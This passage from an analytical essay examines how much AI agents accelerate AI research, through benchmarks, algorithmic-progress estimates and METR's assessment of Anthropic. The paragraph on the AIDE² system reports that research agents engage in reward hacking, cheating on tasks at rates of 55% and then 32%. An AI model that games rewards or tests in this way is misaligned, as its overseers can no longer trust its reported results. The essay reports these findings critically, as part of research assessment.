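All these agents built a way to take measurements before they changed the algorithm, as a good human researcher would. Most submissions show no sign of this step. Chi and colleagues also cite an analysis of Karpathy's autoresearch set-up in which the agent's edits behaved like a search over settings and performed worse than two classical tuning algorithms. This supports the critics who compared autoresearch with AutoML, at least when the agent works on one short program.

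### What would a perfect score mean?

*Introducing RSI Bench* (Yi and Gosai, 2026) reports a broader test with newer models. About 60 AI researchers contributed 45 tasks in ten areas of AI development, including data selection, architecture design and building better evaluators. Again each task starts with working code, and the score is how much of the gap between that code's result and the best possible result the model closes. GPT-6.2 Astra, the strongest of 13 models, closed 29.7% of the gap on average, and Claude Fable 5.2 closed 27.4%. No model averaged more than 6.2% on pre-training tasks.

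Yi and Gosai take this as evidence that recursive self-improvement hasn't arrived. The low numbers are weaker evidence for that than they look, because a perfect score may be unattainable. Zero error on ordinary text, for example, would require a model to predict every next word with certainty, which no method can do because people could have written something else. Suppose the starting code in a pre-training task reaches an error of 3.0, and the best method anyone could devise would reach 2.8. That method would close only 6.7% of the gap between the starting error and zero. An average of 6.2% could therefore be poor or close to the best achievable, depending on how much improvement is possible.

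AI4AI-Bench has the same problem. Neither benchmark's scale includes a human result, so a score such as 30% of the gap closed is useful for comparing an agent with other models but not with a human researcher.

### Weak supervisors and strong models

Anthropic's April 2026 experiment had an upper limit on performance that a good method could reach. It studied how a weaker AI model can supervise the training of a stronger one. This matters for safety because people may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. If the strong model simply learns from the weak one's answers, it may learn the mistakes too.

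The floor was how well the weak supervisor does on its own, and the ceiling was how well the strong model does after training on correct answers. The score was the share of the difference that a method recovers:

(result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Two human researchers spent about a week on the problem and recovered roughly 23% of the gap between the floor and the ceiling. Agents running on Claude recovered 97%. If the floor were 60% accuracy and the ceiling 80%, the researchers would have reached 64.6% and the agents 79.4%.

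The agents proposed hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared their findings with other agents working in parallel. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The agents worked for a combined 800 hours, about ten times as long as two people work in a week, and used about $18,000 of computing. At the rate METR assumed for speedrun contributors, the researchers' week would have cost about $12,500. The agents cost somewhat more and got a much better result, though two people with ten weeks would presumably have recovered more than 23%.

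This is the best evidence so far that agents can handle both the ideas and the work on a research problem. Its main weakness is that the result didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic uses in its products. This makes it more likely that at least part of the gain on small models came from something peculiar to those models and that data, rather than from a general way to supervise stronger systems. The agents had optimised a metric that people had chosen, which didn't measure performance on large models.

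Agents can also improve the way agents do research. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents AIDE², a system in which an AI research agent works on its own research efficiency. On four benchmarks not used to select the improvements, the best agent it found matched or beat one that people had engineered for commercial use. One of them, weather forecasting, was unlike anything the system had practised on. On a separate group of tasks, the rate of reward hacking fell from 55% to 32%, compared with 39% for the human-engineered agent. That is encouraging after InnovationEval, although an agent that cheats in nearly a third of cases still needs a lot of supervision. AIDE² improved how an agent searches but did not change how the underlying models were trained.

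### Picking the next experiment

An inventor also has to decide what to try next. Anthropic tested this using work sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers used Claude on open-ended problems, such as working out why a training run kept crashing. It picked 129 moments when the researcher had taken an unhelpful direction, showed Claude models only the work up to that point, and had each propose a next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session turned out, then judged whether the model's suggestion or the researcher's choice was better. The judge preferred the suggestion from Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, 51% of the time. For Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026, the figure was 64%.

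The choice of cases matters because the test includes only decisions that went badly. Suppose a researcher makes 1,000 decisions, and 100 of them turn out to be detours. A model might suggest something better in 64 of those 100 but choose worse than the researcher in 200 of the other 900. Its test result would look impressive, but following its advice throughout would probably do more harm than good. A colleague with no special talent might also beat the researcher more than half the time on decisions selected because they went badly.

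Anthropic acknowledges that this isn't a like-for-like comparison and uses the human choice as a fixed yardstick, which is sensible because every model faced the same 129 moments. The rise from 51% to 64% amounts to about 17 more wins. With so few cases, each percentage has a margin of error of about eight points either way, so the improvement is probably real but its size is uncertain. A judge from the same model family might also favour suggestions that resemble its own.

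METR's latest results are less favourable to the models. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updates METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete, measured by how long the task takes people. In the original data, the horizon of leading models doubled every four months. The update added much longer tasks and some that depend on judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one of the judgement tasks, models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did.

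Designing useful tests is a large part of AI research, so failing at it completely is a serious gap. The standard is also harsh, because METR's staff design such tests for a living and would probably reject most suggestions from other people too.

The time-horizon trend looks solid. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed it to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves were much less certain, and a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

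But a solid trend on checkable tasks doesn't show how agents perform on messier ones. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons estimated from benchmarks with those OpenAI and Google measured on their own internal work. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The OpenAI data come from the company's *Research acceleration* (2026), which describes how coding agents are speeding up its research and where their performance remains uneven. The comparison covers different kinds of task, which must explain some of the difference, but it is hard to see how that could explain all of a 33-fold gap.

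### Why the results differ so much

| Test | What the agent had to find | What 100% means | Best average result | Among the models tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InnovationEval | a new post-training method | the gain from SDPO | 15–35% (one run) | GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 |
| AI4AI-Bench | a better training algorithm | a perfect model | about 17% | Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol |
| RSI Bench | improvements in ten areas | the best possible score | 29.7% | GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 |
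| Weak-to-strong | a way to supervise a stronger model | training on correct answers | 97% | Claude, in April 2026 |

The percentages have different denominators, so they can't be used to rank the tests. The human baselines also differ, since Anthropic's agents had to beat one week of work by two people, while Epoch's had to match a finished paper whose value was already established.

Agents do best when they can tell quickly whether an idea worked. In Anthropic's training-code test they only had to time a program, while InnovationEval required them to train a model. For some of their experiments, Hübotter and colleagues used four chips for about six hours per run, or 24 chip-hours. At that rate, 3,000 chip-hours allow 125 runs, enough to test about 40 ideas three times each to average out the noise. AlphaEvolve needs thousands of samples to improve a program, so an agent with 40 tries can't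 rely on search and has to start with good ideas. OpenRSI, an open research community, is preparing larger tasks that use up to about 20,000 chip-hours per run, which would cost around $60,000 at $3 per chip-hour.

Agents' success also depends on how much people have already decided for them. Anthropic's researchers gave their agents an open question, but also a performance floor, a ceiling and a reliable way to measure progress between them. METR's test-design task left the models to work out what was worth measuring, and they produced nothing that METR wanted. This weakness in research judgement may not limit AI development as a whole, because people can keep supplying the judgement themselves.

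The models also changed quickly during 2026. Opus 5, the best system in AI4AI-Bench in August, was two releases behind by December. On RSI Bench, GPT-6.2 Astra scored about four points higher than GPT-6 Astra, and the companies have stronger models that outsiders can't test. Owen and Bye expect to repeat InnovationEval as models improve, but the newest models have probably already trained on the SDPO paper, so a fair test needs another good method that isn't in their training data.

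## How much of AI progress comes from better algorithms?

Better algorithms probably account for about half of AI progress, if "algorithms" includes better training data. Most of the rest comes from computing power. Agents that find better algorithms therefore speed up only one of the two main sources of progress. That source is also much harder to measure than computing power, and estimates of how quickly AI training becomes more efficient range from less than twofold a year to 60-fold.

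### Effective compute

Effective compute is physical computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. If a new training method matches the old one's performance with a third of the computing power, efficiency has tripled, and a company that switches to the new method gets three times as much effective compute from the same chips.

Suppose that each year a company quadruples the computing power used for its largest training run and makes its algorithms three times as efficient. Its effective compute then grows 12-fold a year. After three years, the largest run uses 64 times as much computing power as at the start, but training an equally good model with the original algorithms would take 1,728 times as much.

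The real rates are probably similar. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the computing power behind leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Genewein and colleagues multiply yearly gains of 1.5 times from better chips, 2.5 times from higher investment and 3 times from algorithms to get 11.25, which they round down to 10.

Performance tends to rise by a similar amount each time effective compute grows tenfold, so we can compare the two contributions on a logarithmic scale. Algorithms then account for log 3 / log 12, or 44%, of the imaginary company's progress. If agents doubled the speed of algorithmic progress, efficiency would rise ninefold a year and effective compute 36-fold, making overall progress 1.44 times as fast. The two contributions add up and proceed in parallel, so Amdahl's law doesn't cap the speedup. If algorithms improved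 ten times as fast, overall progress would be about five times as fast. These calculations assume that a better algorithm gives the same benefit at every scale, which is doubtful.

### Estimating efficiency from old models

Measuring algorithmic progress is simple in principle. Researchers train models of several sizes with a 2023 recipe and others with a 2025 recipe, then plot each group's scores against the computing power used in training. If the 2023 curve reaches a score of 60% at 10^24 operations and the 2025 curve reaches it at 10^23, efficiency has improved tenfold in two years, or about 3.2-fold a year.

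Companies seldom publish such families of models, and many don't disclose how much training compute they used. Researchers therefore have to pool models from different developers, and Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) describes two ways to do this. One is to pick a score and track the least training compute that any model has needed to reach it. With few models, this method can produce wildly inaccurate estimates. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold gain every month would compound to a gain of 5^12, or about 244 million times, in a year.

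The other way is to fit a single statistical model to all the scores, dates and amounts of computing power. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, did this with 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They started from a known formula for a model's error in predicting text:

error = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

*N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants. They then let each parameter and each token count for more every year, with a steady rate for each estimated from the data. Training compute is proportional to *N* × *D*, so the two rates together give the gain in efficiency.

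"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" (Ho et al., 2024) estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given performance halved every 8.4 months, which means algorithms became 2.7 times as efficient each year. The 95% confidence interval is 4.5 to 14.3 months, or 6.3-fold to 1.8-fold a year. Extrapolated from 2014 to 2023, the trend implies that algorithms became about 22,000 times as efficient, while physical computing power grew about a million-fold. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms would then account for 42% of the growth in effective compute, which is physical computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Another calculation in the paper divides up the improvement in performance itself and attributes only 5–40% of it to algorithms.

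No comparison in their data shows a gain near 22,000-fold, or even 10,000-fold. Algorithms also improved at the same time as computers got bigger, so it is hard to tell how much of the progress came from each. According to Epoch AI, the researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that, because of this problem, the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower than the estimate.

### The newest estimates

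Recent estimates are mostly higher. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on one scale of capability by combining their scores on 38 benchmarks. To separate algorithms from computing power, they used three families of Meta's Llama models. Each family shares a recipe and differs mainly in size, so it shows how much capability extra computing power buys. If *k* is the capability gained per unit of the logarithm of computing power, and Δ*b* is the yearly gain at the frontier that computing power doesn't explain, efficiency grows each year by a factor of

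exp(Δ*b* / *k*)

With their averages of 0.297 and 0.168, this comes to about 6. But the Llama 2 family alone gives 4, and the Llama 3.1 family alone gives 20. The estimates of *k* from these two families are 0.20 and 0.12, and this fairly small difference has a large effect because *k* is in an exponent.

The highest figures come from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which tracked the most efficient models at each level of capability from 2023 to 2025. The median efficiency gain was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was 60-fold. These figures measure how fast developers catch up with a level that somebody has already reached. A small model can catch up by learning from a large model's answers, and the usual accounting omits the computing power used to train the large one. Catch-up gains therefore probably overstate how fast the best models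 could improve with the same computing power.

| Estimate | What it covers | Efficiency gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | pre-training, 2012–2023 | 2.7 times | 1.8–6.3 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | mostly pre-training | 6 times | 1–50 |
| MIRI | catching up, 2023–2025 | 16–60 times | 2–200 (forecast for the next year) |
| Epoch AI | all training, best guess | 10 times | 2–50 |

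In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) give algorithms a much smaller role. Across 809 models, they attribute 80–90% of performance at the frontier to training compute. Improvements shared by the whole industry made training 7.5 times as efficient between early 2023 and late 2024, a gain of roughly threefold a year. Over the same period, the compute used to train the best model in their data rose almost 5,000-fold.

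That last number is questionable because their best early model is Llama 2 70B, even though GPT-4, which is larger and more capable, came out in the same period. At Epoch AI's growth rate of fivefold a year, computing power would have grown only about 15-fold and would account for a little under 60% of the improvement.

This is closer to other estimates. Eli Lifland's *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* estimates that software, meaning algorithms and data together, accounts for about 55% of progress. Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) collects estimates between 40% and 52%. These shares vary less than the yearly rates, partly because taking logarithms compresses the differences. With computing power growing fivefold a year, even efficiency estimates ranging from 3-fold to 10-fold a year put software's share between 41% and 59%.

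### Two inventions behind most of the gain

All these estimates treat algorithmic progress as a residual, the part of progress that computing power doesn't explain. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find the inventions behind the 22,000-fold gain in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They took a small modern transformer, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more computing power the model needed to reach the same error. Most improvements reduced the computing power needed by less than a factor of two. All the improvements and the switch from LSTMs, an earlier type of recurrent network, to transformers together made training 7.9 times as efficient. Multiplying the separate gains would give 21.7, so the improvements overlap a lot.

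Allowing for better data and a few other changes they didn't test, the total for small models stays below 100. The missing gain appears only at larger scales. To reach a fairly high error, an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing power as a transformer. To reach a lower error, it needed 29 times as much. Gundlach and colleagues extended the two curves to the computing power of notable models in 2023, about 10^22 operations:

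| Change | Efficiency gain at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 352 times |
| Better balance between model size and data | 3.7 times |
| All other improvements counted | 2.6 times |
| Together | about 3,360 times |

The second row refers to a correction that DeepMind researchers made in 2022. Developers had been following a rule that put too much of any extra computing power into larger models and too little into more training data. Both this correction and the transformer are scale-dependent, meaning they cut the computing power needed by a larger factor in larger training runs. Together they account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale.

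If that is right, much of the apparent progress from new algorithms came from just two inventions, whose benefits grew each year as companies bought more chips. Anyone who kept training at 10^16 operations would have seen only about a 20-fold gain from better algorithms in a decade, less than the 32-fold gain from better hardware under Moore's law.

The measured rate also depends on which algorithm is used as the baseline. Mixture-of-experts transformers, which use only some of their parameters for each token, improve by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM as computing power grows. They show no yearly improvement relative to an ordinary transformer, because they are about twice as efficient at every level of computing power.

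The extrapolation is the weak point, because the LSTM experiments used fewer than 10^17 operations and the curves have to hold over a further factor of 100,000 in compute. An earlier version of the paper put the total gain at 6,930x instead of 3,360x, and Tadepalli still uses the older figure. The main finding is more robust than the total, because the two inventions still account for most of the gain even if the difference between the curves' slopes is off by 25%.

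Effective compute is a less useful idea when gains from algorithms depend on scale. The formula treats doubling efficiency and doubling the number of chips as interchangeable, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) warns that the usual estimates no longer measure the effect of better algorithms if progress is faster at large scales. In the earlier example, a company whose computing power stopped growing would still gain threefold a year from algorithms. But if most of that gain came from using old inventions at larger scales, most of it would stop when the company's computing power stopped growing.

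### What agents can learn from small models

An AI agent with a small compute budget would have noticed the transformer, which was almost eight times as efficient as the LSTM even in small tests. It would probably have missed the better balance between model size and training data, because the old and new rules for setting that balance were about equally efficient at the sizes researchers originally tested. The difference grew only at larger sizes.

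Agents could test each candidate at several small sizes and extrapolate, as Gundlach and colleagues did. These tests are quick, since a run of 10^18 operations takes roughly 40 minutes on one Nvidia H100 chip, but extrapolation magnifies small errors in the trend. An advantage that grows 2.5-fold with every tenfold increase in computing power grows 98-fold over five such increases, while one that grows twofold each time grows only 32-fold. The noise in a few small runs could easily hide the difference between those two growth rates.

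Some improvements can't be tested on small models. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, point out that much research on models has gone into keeping large runs from breaking down, for example by stopping the updates from exploding. A small model may never have the problems these methods solve. Reinforcement learning also teaches nothing to a model that always fails, so using it to train GPT-2 to reason would probably not have worked.

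Agents confined to small models would therefore mostly find improvements that work at every size. Gundlach and colleagues attribute a 2.6-fold gain over 11 years to these improvements, or about 9% a year. Agents could presumably find them much faster than people did, but only if many more remain.

### Data, post-training and new abilities

Epoch AI has another reason to doubt that algorithms alone explain the rapid gains. If efficiency improved tenfold a year, it would have risen about a million-fold in the nearly six years between GPT-2 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. Yet the two models have fairly similar designs, while their training data differs enormously.

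Patel and Han tested this directly by combining public model recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public datasets from the same years, training small models on the combinations, and scoring them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. With the largest compute budget, 10^19 operations, the newer data made training 12 times as efficient, and the newer recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. Upgrading both made it about 15 times as efficient, a gain of 1.57 times per year. Multiplying the separate gains would give 44 times, so the two figures only roughly separate the contribution of data from that of recipes.

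Gundlach and colleagues measured error on a fixed body of text, while Patel and Han used exam-style questions, and developers can choose training data that suits such questions. This probably explains part of their disagreement over what drove progress. Data quality may also matter less in large models, which have enough capacity to learn from mediocre text too.

Agents might find better data more easily than better architectures. Patel and Han cite Ryan Greenblatt's point that automated researchers could test many data improvements by filtering the data differently, training a model on it and measuring how well the model performs. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Millidge (2025) sees signs that algorithms themselves have started to contribute more again, including the first successes of reinforcement learning and the spread of the Muon optimiser.

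Post-training is the largest gap in the estimates, because companies publish little about how much computing power it takes. Epoch AI estimates that early reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, did as well on some science and mathematics benchmarks as ordinary models with ten times the training compute. Since these models appeared in September 2024, the best score on Epoch AI's capability index has risen by 14 points a year, while the best score among models that don't reason this way has risen by 6. Part of that gain depends on using more computing power for each answer.

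Efficiency in running models has to be estimated separately from efficiency in training them. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of a given level of benchmark performance falls 5-fold to 10-fold a year, with algorithms accounting for about 3-fold after excluding the effects of cheaper hardware and competition. Running models more efficiently may matter more for the feedback loop than cheaper training, because it determines how many agents a company can run on the chips it has. In Tadepalli's model of the loop, the rate at which this efficiency improves contributes more uncertainty than all the other inputs combined.

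A ratio of computing power also can't describe an ability that the old method would never have produced with any amount of computing power. A much larger GPT-2 would have predicted text better, but nothing in its training would have taught it to spend days on a programming task, run its own tests and fix what failed. On the other hand, developers can train their models specifically for the benchmarks, which makes progress look faster than it is.

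### How much room is left?

Some past gains can't be repeated. Developers can remove duplicate pages from their training data only once, as Tadepalli notes, and they can correct the balance between model size and data only once. Most of the datasets that Patel and Han compared are selections from the same archive of web pages, and there must be a limit to how good a selection can be. Synthetic data might avoid that limit, but Patel and Han didn't test it. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) looks for limits of this kind and concludes that they would slow rapid progress but not stop it.

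Algorithmic progress is also limited by how small a capable model can be. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so a run that uses less compute has to use fewer parameters for each token or fewer tokens. Suppose a leading model takes 10^26 operations to train, and efficiency improves tenfold a year for six more years. An equally good model would then take 10^20 operations, enough to train a billion parameters on 17 billion tokens. At 16 bits each, a billion parameters take up two gigabytes. If the model used only a tenth of its parameters for each token, it could have ten billion, but all the information it needed would still have to fit into 20 gigabytes. A model that looked up facts elsewhere would need to store less, but another million-fold gain looks optimistic.

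Smaller gains seem much more plausible, because developers still differ widely in efficiency. Mertens and colleagues found that some developers were up to 61 times as efficient as others with small models. Even after they adjusted for developer and release date, models near the top of the range were 41 times as efficient as models near the bottom. Some of this gap reflects specialisation, since a model built for one purpose can look inefficient on a general test. The rest suggests that many companies could improve a lot just by copying methods that already work, though this would help the leaders least.

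Epoch AI asks why nobody has already found large gains that don't depend on scale, if such gains are easy to find. But a company with thousands of automated researchers could look much harder. Human learning is also evidence that far better methods exist. By adulthood a person has heard or read perhaps a few hundred million words, while Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens, tens of thousands of times as many.

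The comparison somewhat overstates how efficiently people learn, since evolution shaped the brain in advance and children also learn by seeing and touching things. But the gap is so large that closing even a small part of it would matter. Patel (2026), in *The sample efficiency black hole*, doubts that models have become much better at learning from limited data in recent years, and thinks developers have mostly given them broader and better data instead. If so, past methods have made little progress on the most valuable improvement left, and finding it would probably take the kind of invention that agents have so far been worst at.

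## How much faster is AI development already?

At Anthropic, the company we have the best outside evidence about, models were probably improving about twice as fast in October 2026 as they had before October 2025, and AI was probably the main reason. That estimate comes from METR, which wouldn't have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times. Companies' own numbers are often much larger. Anthropic's engineers merge eight times as much code as they used to, and in an informal poll its staff said AI made them 12 times faster at their own work. These numbers are compatible with METR's estimate because they measure code output and staff members' speed at their own work, not how fast models improve.

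### From a faster task to faster progress

People use "speed-up" for three quantities: how much faster a single task gets done, how much more a person or team achieves, and how much faster the models improve. A large speed-up on a single task can lead to only a small increase in how fast the models improve.

By Amdahl's law, if coding takes up half of a researcher's time and an agent makes it eight times as fast, the researcher gets through about 1.8 times as many experiments.

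The extra experiments also need chips. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has suggested a rough formula for this, which Kwa (2026) uses in a note on METR's website:

speed of research = (labour uplift)^0.55 · (increase in computing power)^0.45

With the same chips, 1.8 times the labour makes research about 1.4 times as fast. If better algorithms and data account for half of AI progress, and computing power growing at its usual rate accounts for the other half, the models improve 0.5 + 0.5 · 1.4 = 1.2 times as fast, so the eightfold speed-up in coding speeds up progress by 20%.

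Output is the hardest of the three to define. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* uses a strict definition called serial labor acceleration. It equals four if AI helps Anthropic as much as having no AI but technical employees who did everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. An engineer who writes four times as much code may have a serial labor acceleration well below four.

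### What Anthropic reports about its own work

Before Anthropic launched its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code the company merged. By May 2026, it wrote more than 80%. Anthropic also reports that the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, after four years of almost no change.

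Anthropic calls the eightfold increase "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true productivity gain, since lines of code measure quantity, not quality. In March 2026 it polled 130 people on its research teams, and the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI. Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower. Tom's Hardware notes that the numbers were unaudited and came out days after the company filed to go public.

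Some of the most impressive examples are also the hardest to value. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. Anthropic presents it as work that wouldn't have happened otherwise. If nobody would have paid an engineer to spend four years on it, it was worth less than four years of engineering.

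Redwood Research considered it very unlikely that Anthropic's models were producing a fourfold serial labor acceleration. There are good reasons to distrust staff estimates in general. In an early 2025 experiment, METR randomly chose which tasks open-source developers could use AI for. As Kwa recounts, the developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower. METR (2026) also criticised an earlier staff survey that Anthropic had used as evidence in its February risk report, because the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing response as a "no".

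Models have improved a lot since early 2025, so the slowdown result is out of date. Fair experiments have also become harder to run. In an update to its developer study, METR (2026) reports that 30–50% of developers held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. The study therefore missed many of the tasks where AI helps most, and METR thinks its new estimate of the speedup is probably too low.

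### Usage at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI mostly reports how much its researchers use agents. In mid-August 2026, the median researcher used more than $600 of tokens a day at the prices customers pay, or over $130,000 in a year of 220 working days. A researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000 a day, or over $1.5 million a year. OpenAI counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including managers and people who build infrastructure.

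The best-known figure is that agents worked 3.1 workdays for every human workday. As eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* (2026) explains, this means 24.8 agent-hours for every eight hours of human work, summed across all agents running at the same time. Until June, agents' total running time had been below the human staff's total working time. The figure measures time, not results, so six hours an agent spends on a hopeless approach count as much as six hours spent finding a better optimiser.

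OpenAI sorted the agents' output using Epoch AI's list of research tasks and found that every category grew between January and August, notably technical help and monitoring runs. High-level planning remained a minimal share. That share probably understates how much agents help with planning, since choosing which of ten ideas to test may take a page of text, while the code for the test may take thousands of lines. People were still heavily involved in the longer tasks. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention.

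Researchers at OpenAI were also running more experiments each than at any time since the company began keeping track in January 2025. Their supply of chips had grown a lot over the same period, so agents don't explain the whole increase. The most convincing evidence that agents help comes from the office hours that several teams held for colleagues whose experiments had broken. Attendance fell so far in 2026 that one team stopped holding them. OpenAI expects a smaller speedup in overall progress than in these measures.

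Google DeepMind has published less, but in an interview published on 29 November 2026, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent progress and faster releases, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Google had launched four Gemini 4 models that autumn. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* (2026) adds that agents already control part of the computing power used to develop the next Gemini models.

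Kavukcuoglu used the term loosely, for AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors. Anthropic uses it more strictly, for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously. More frequent releases are also weak evidence of faster progress, because a company can release models twice as often and improve each one half as much.

### What does eight times more code imply?

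Kwa tried to get from Anthropic's code figure to an estimate of how much more its researchers achieve. The simplest version treats research output as a product of two inputs:

output = code^*a* · other work^(1 − *a*)

Here *a* is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI, and "other work" is everything else, such as thinking, writing and running experiments. Kwa sets *a* at one half, roughly the middle of colleagues' guesses. If researchers produce eight times as much code and do the same amount of other work, output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.83.

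This formula assumes that extra code can substitute moderately well for other work, as measured by the elasticity of substitution, σ. When σ is zero, each piece of code is useful only with a matching amount of other work, which gives Amdahl's law. Researchers who spent half their time coding could then at most double their output, and they would have no use for more than twice as much code. Anthropic's eightfold increase in code therefore rules out this case, provided the new code is as useful as the old.

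For other values of σ, Kwa assumes that researchers divide their time in the way that produces the most research. If AI makes each hour of coding *s* times as productive, then

uplift = (½ · *s*^(σ − 1) + ½)^(1/(σ − 1))

code output = *s*^σ · uplift^(1 − σ)

At σ = 1, where the first equation breaks down, the simple product formula applies. Setting code output to eight gives these results:

| σ | Coding speed-up per hour | Share of time spent coding | Uplift in output |
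|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114 times | 3.5% | 2.56 times |
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 times |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 times |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 times |

The uplift hardly changes. If extra code is of little use by itself, researchers spend less time coding, so AI would have to make them extremely fast at it for them to have produced eight times as much code. If extra code is very useful, they spend most of their time coding, and a much smaller speed-up per hour is enough. Kwa doubts that the speed-up per hour exceeds 23 times or that Anthropic's researchers spend less than 17% of their time coding, which would put σ above about 0.5.

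The argument depends heavily on whether eight times as many lines means eight times as much useful code, but not much on σ. In METR's early 2025 experiment, developers wrote an estimated 1.83 times as many lines when they could use AI (range 1.22 to 2.57). Dividing eight by 1.83 leaves 4.4 times as much code, for which the simple formula gives an uplift of 2.1.

Kwa reasonably replies that wordiness can't explain most of the later growth in Anthropic's code per person, which rose from 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025 to 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and eight times in the second. Claude already wrote most of the code at the start of this period, and newer models don't seem much wordier.

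Low-value code is a bigger problem. When code takes almost no effort to write, people ask for charts, tools and tests they would never have written by hand. Nate Rush, a colleague of Kwa's at METR, suggested that the code might be 1.5 times as wordy and that about half of it might be nearly worthless. Those figures would leave about 2.7 times as much useful code and an uplift of only 1.6. Researchers may also write more code than is useful because they enjoy working with agents, which would break the assumption that they divide their time optimally.

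However, the calculation counts only AI's help with code. Kwa's central estimate is an uplift of about 2.5, and others at METR disagree with it. The estimate seems plausible, but modest changes to the assumptions about code quality would bring it below two. Anthropic could reduce this uncertainty by having a model delete every unnecessary line from samples of old and new code, then comparing how much remains.

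### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, directly measured how fast Anthropic's models improve, which estimates of researchers' output don't establish. METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at the company from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they interviewed employees about fifteen times and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. They could not try the unreleased models, but they hadn't asked to.

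METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free tokens, which it used mostly to analyse data. One team member had discussed a job at Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work.

The larger problem is that Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the report. It removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks and forecasts for future models. Anthropic's reason was that this information could help other developers speed up. Midway through the work, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and making models more capable.

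METR kept control of its conclusions and could tell readers where a deletion mattered, but outsiders can't check the central judgement. METR reports that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to put it together. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the deletions made the work harder to check. McCandlish agreed with many of the conclusions and wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much".

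### Comparing the slopes

The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR could date unreleased models by when most Anthropic employees got access to them.

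That interval is narrower than the real uncertainty because, as Brinsa explains, it covers only the error in each model's score. The index also depends on an assumption about how the difficulty of the tasks is distributed. If the hardest tasks are assumed to be much further apart in difficulty than the easy ones, solving a few more of them counts as a big advance, and recent models look better. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable assumptions, and METR found that most of these fit the data about equally well.

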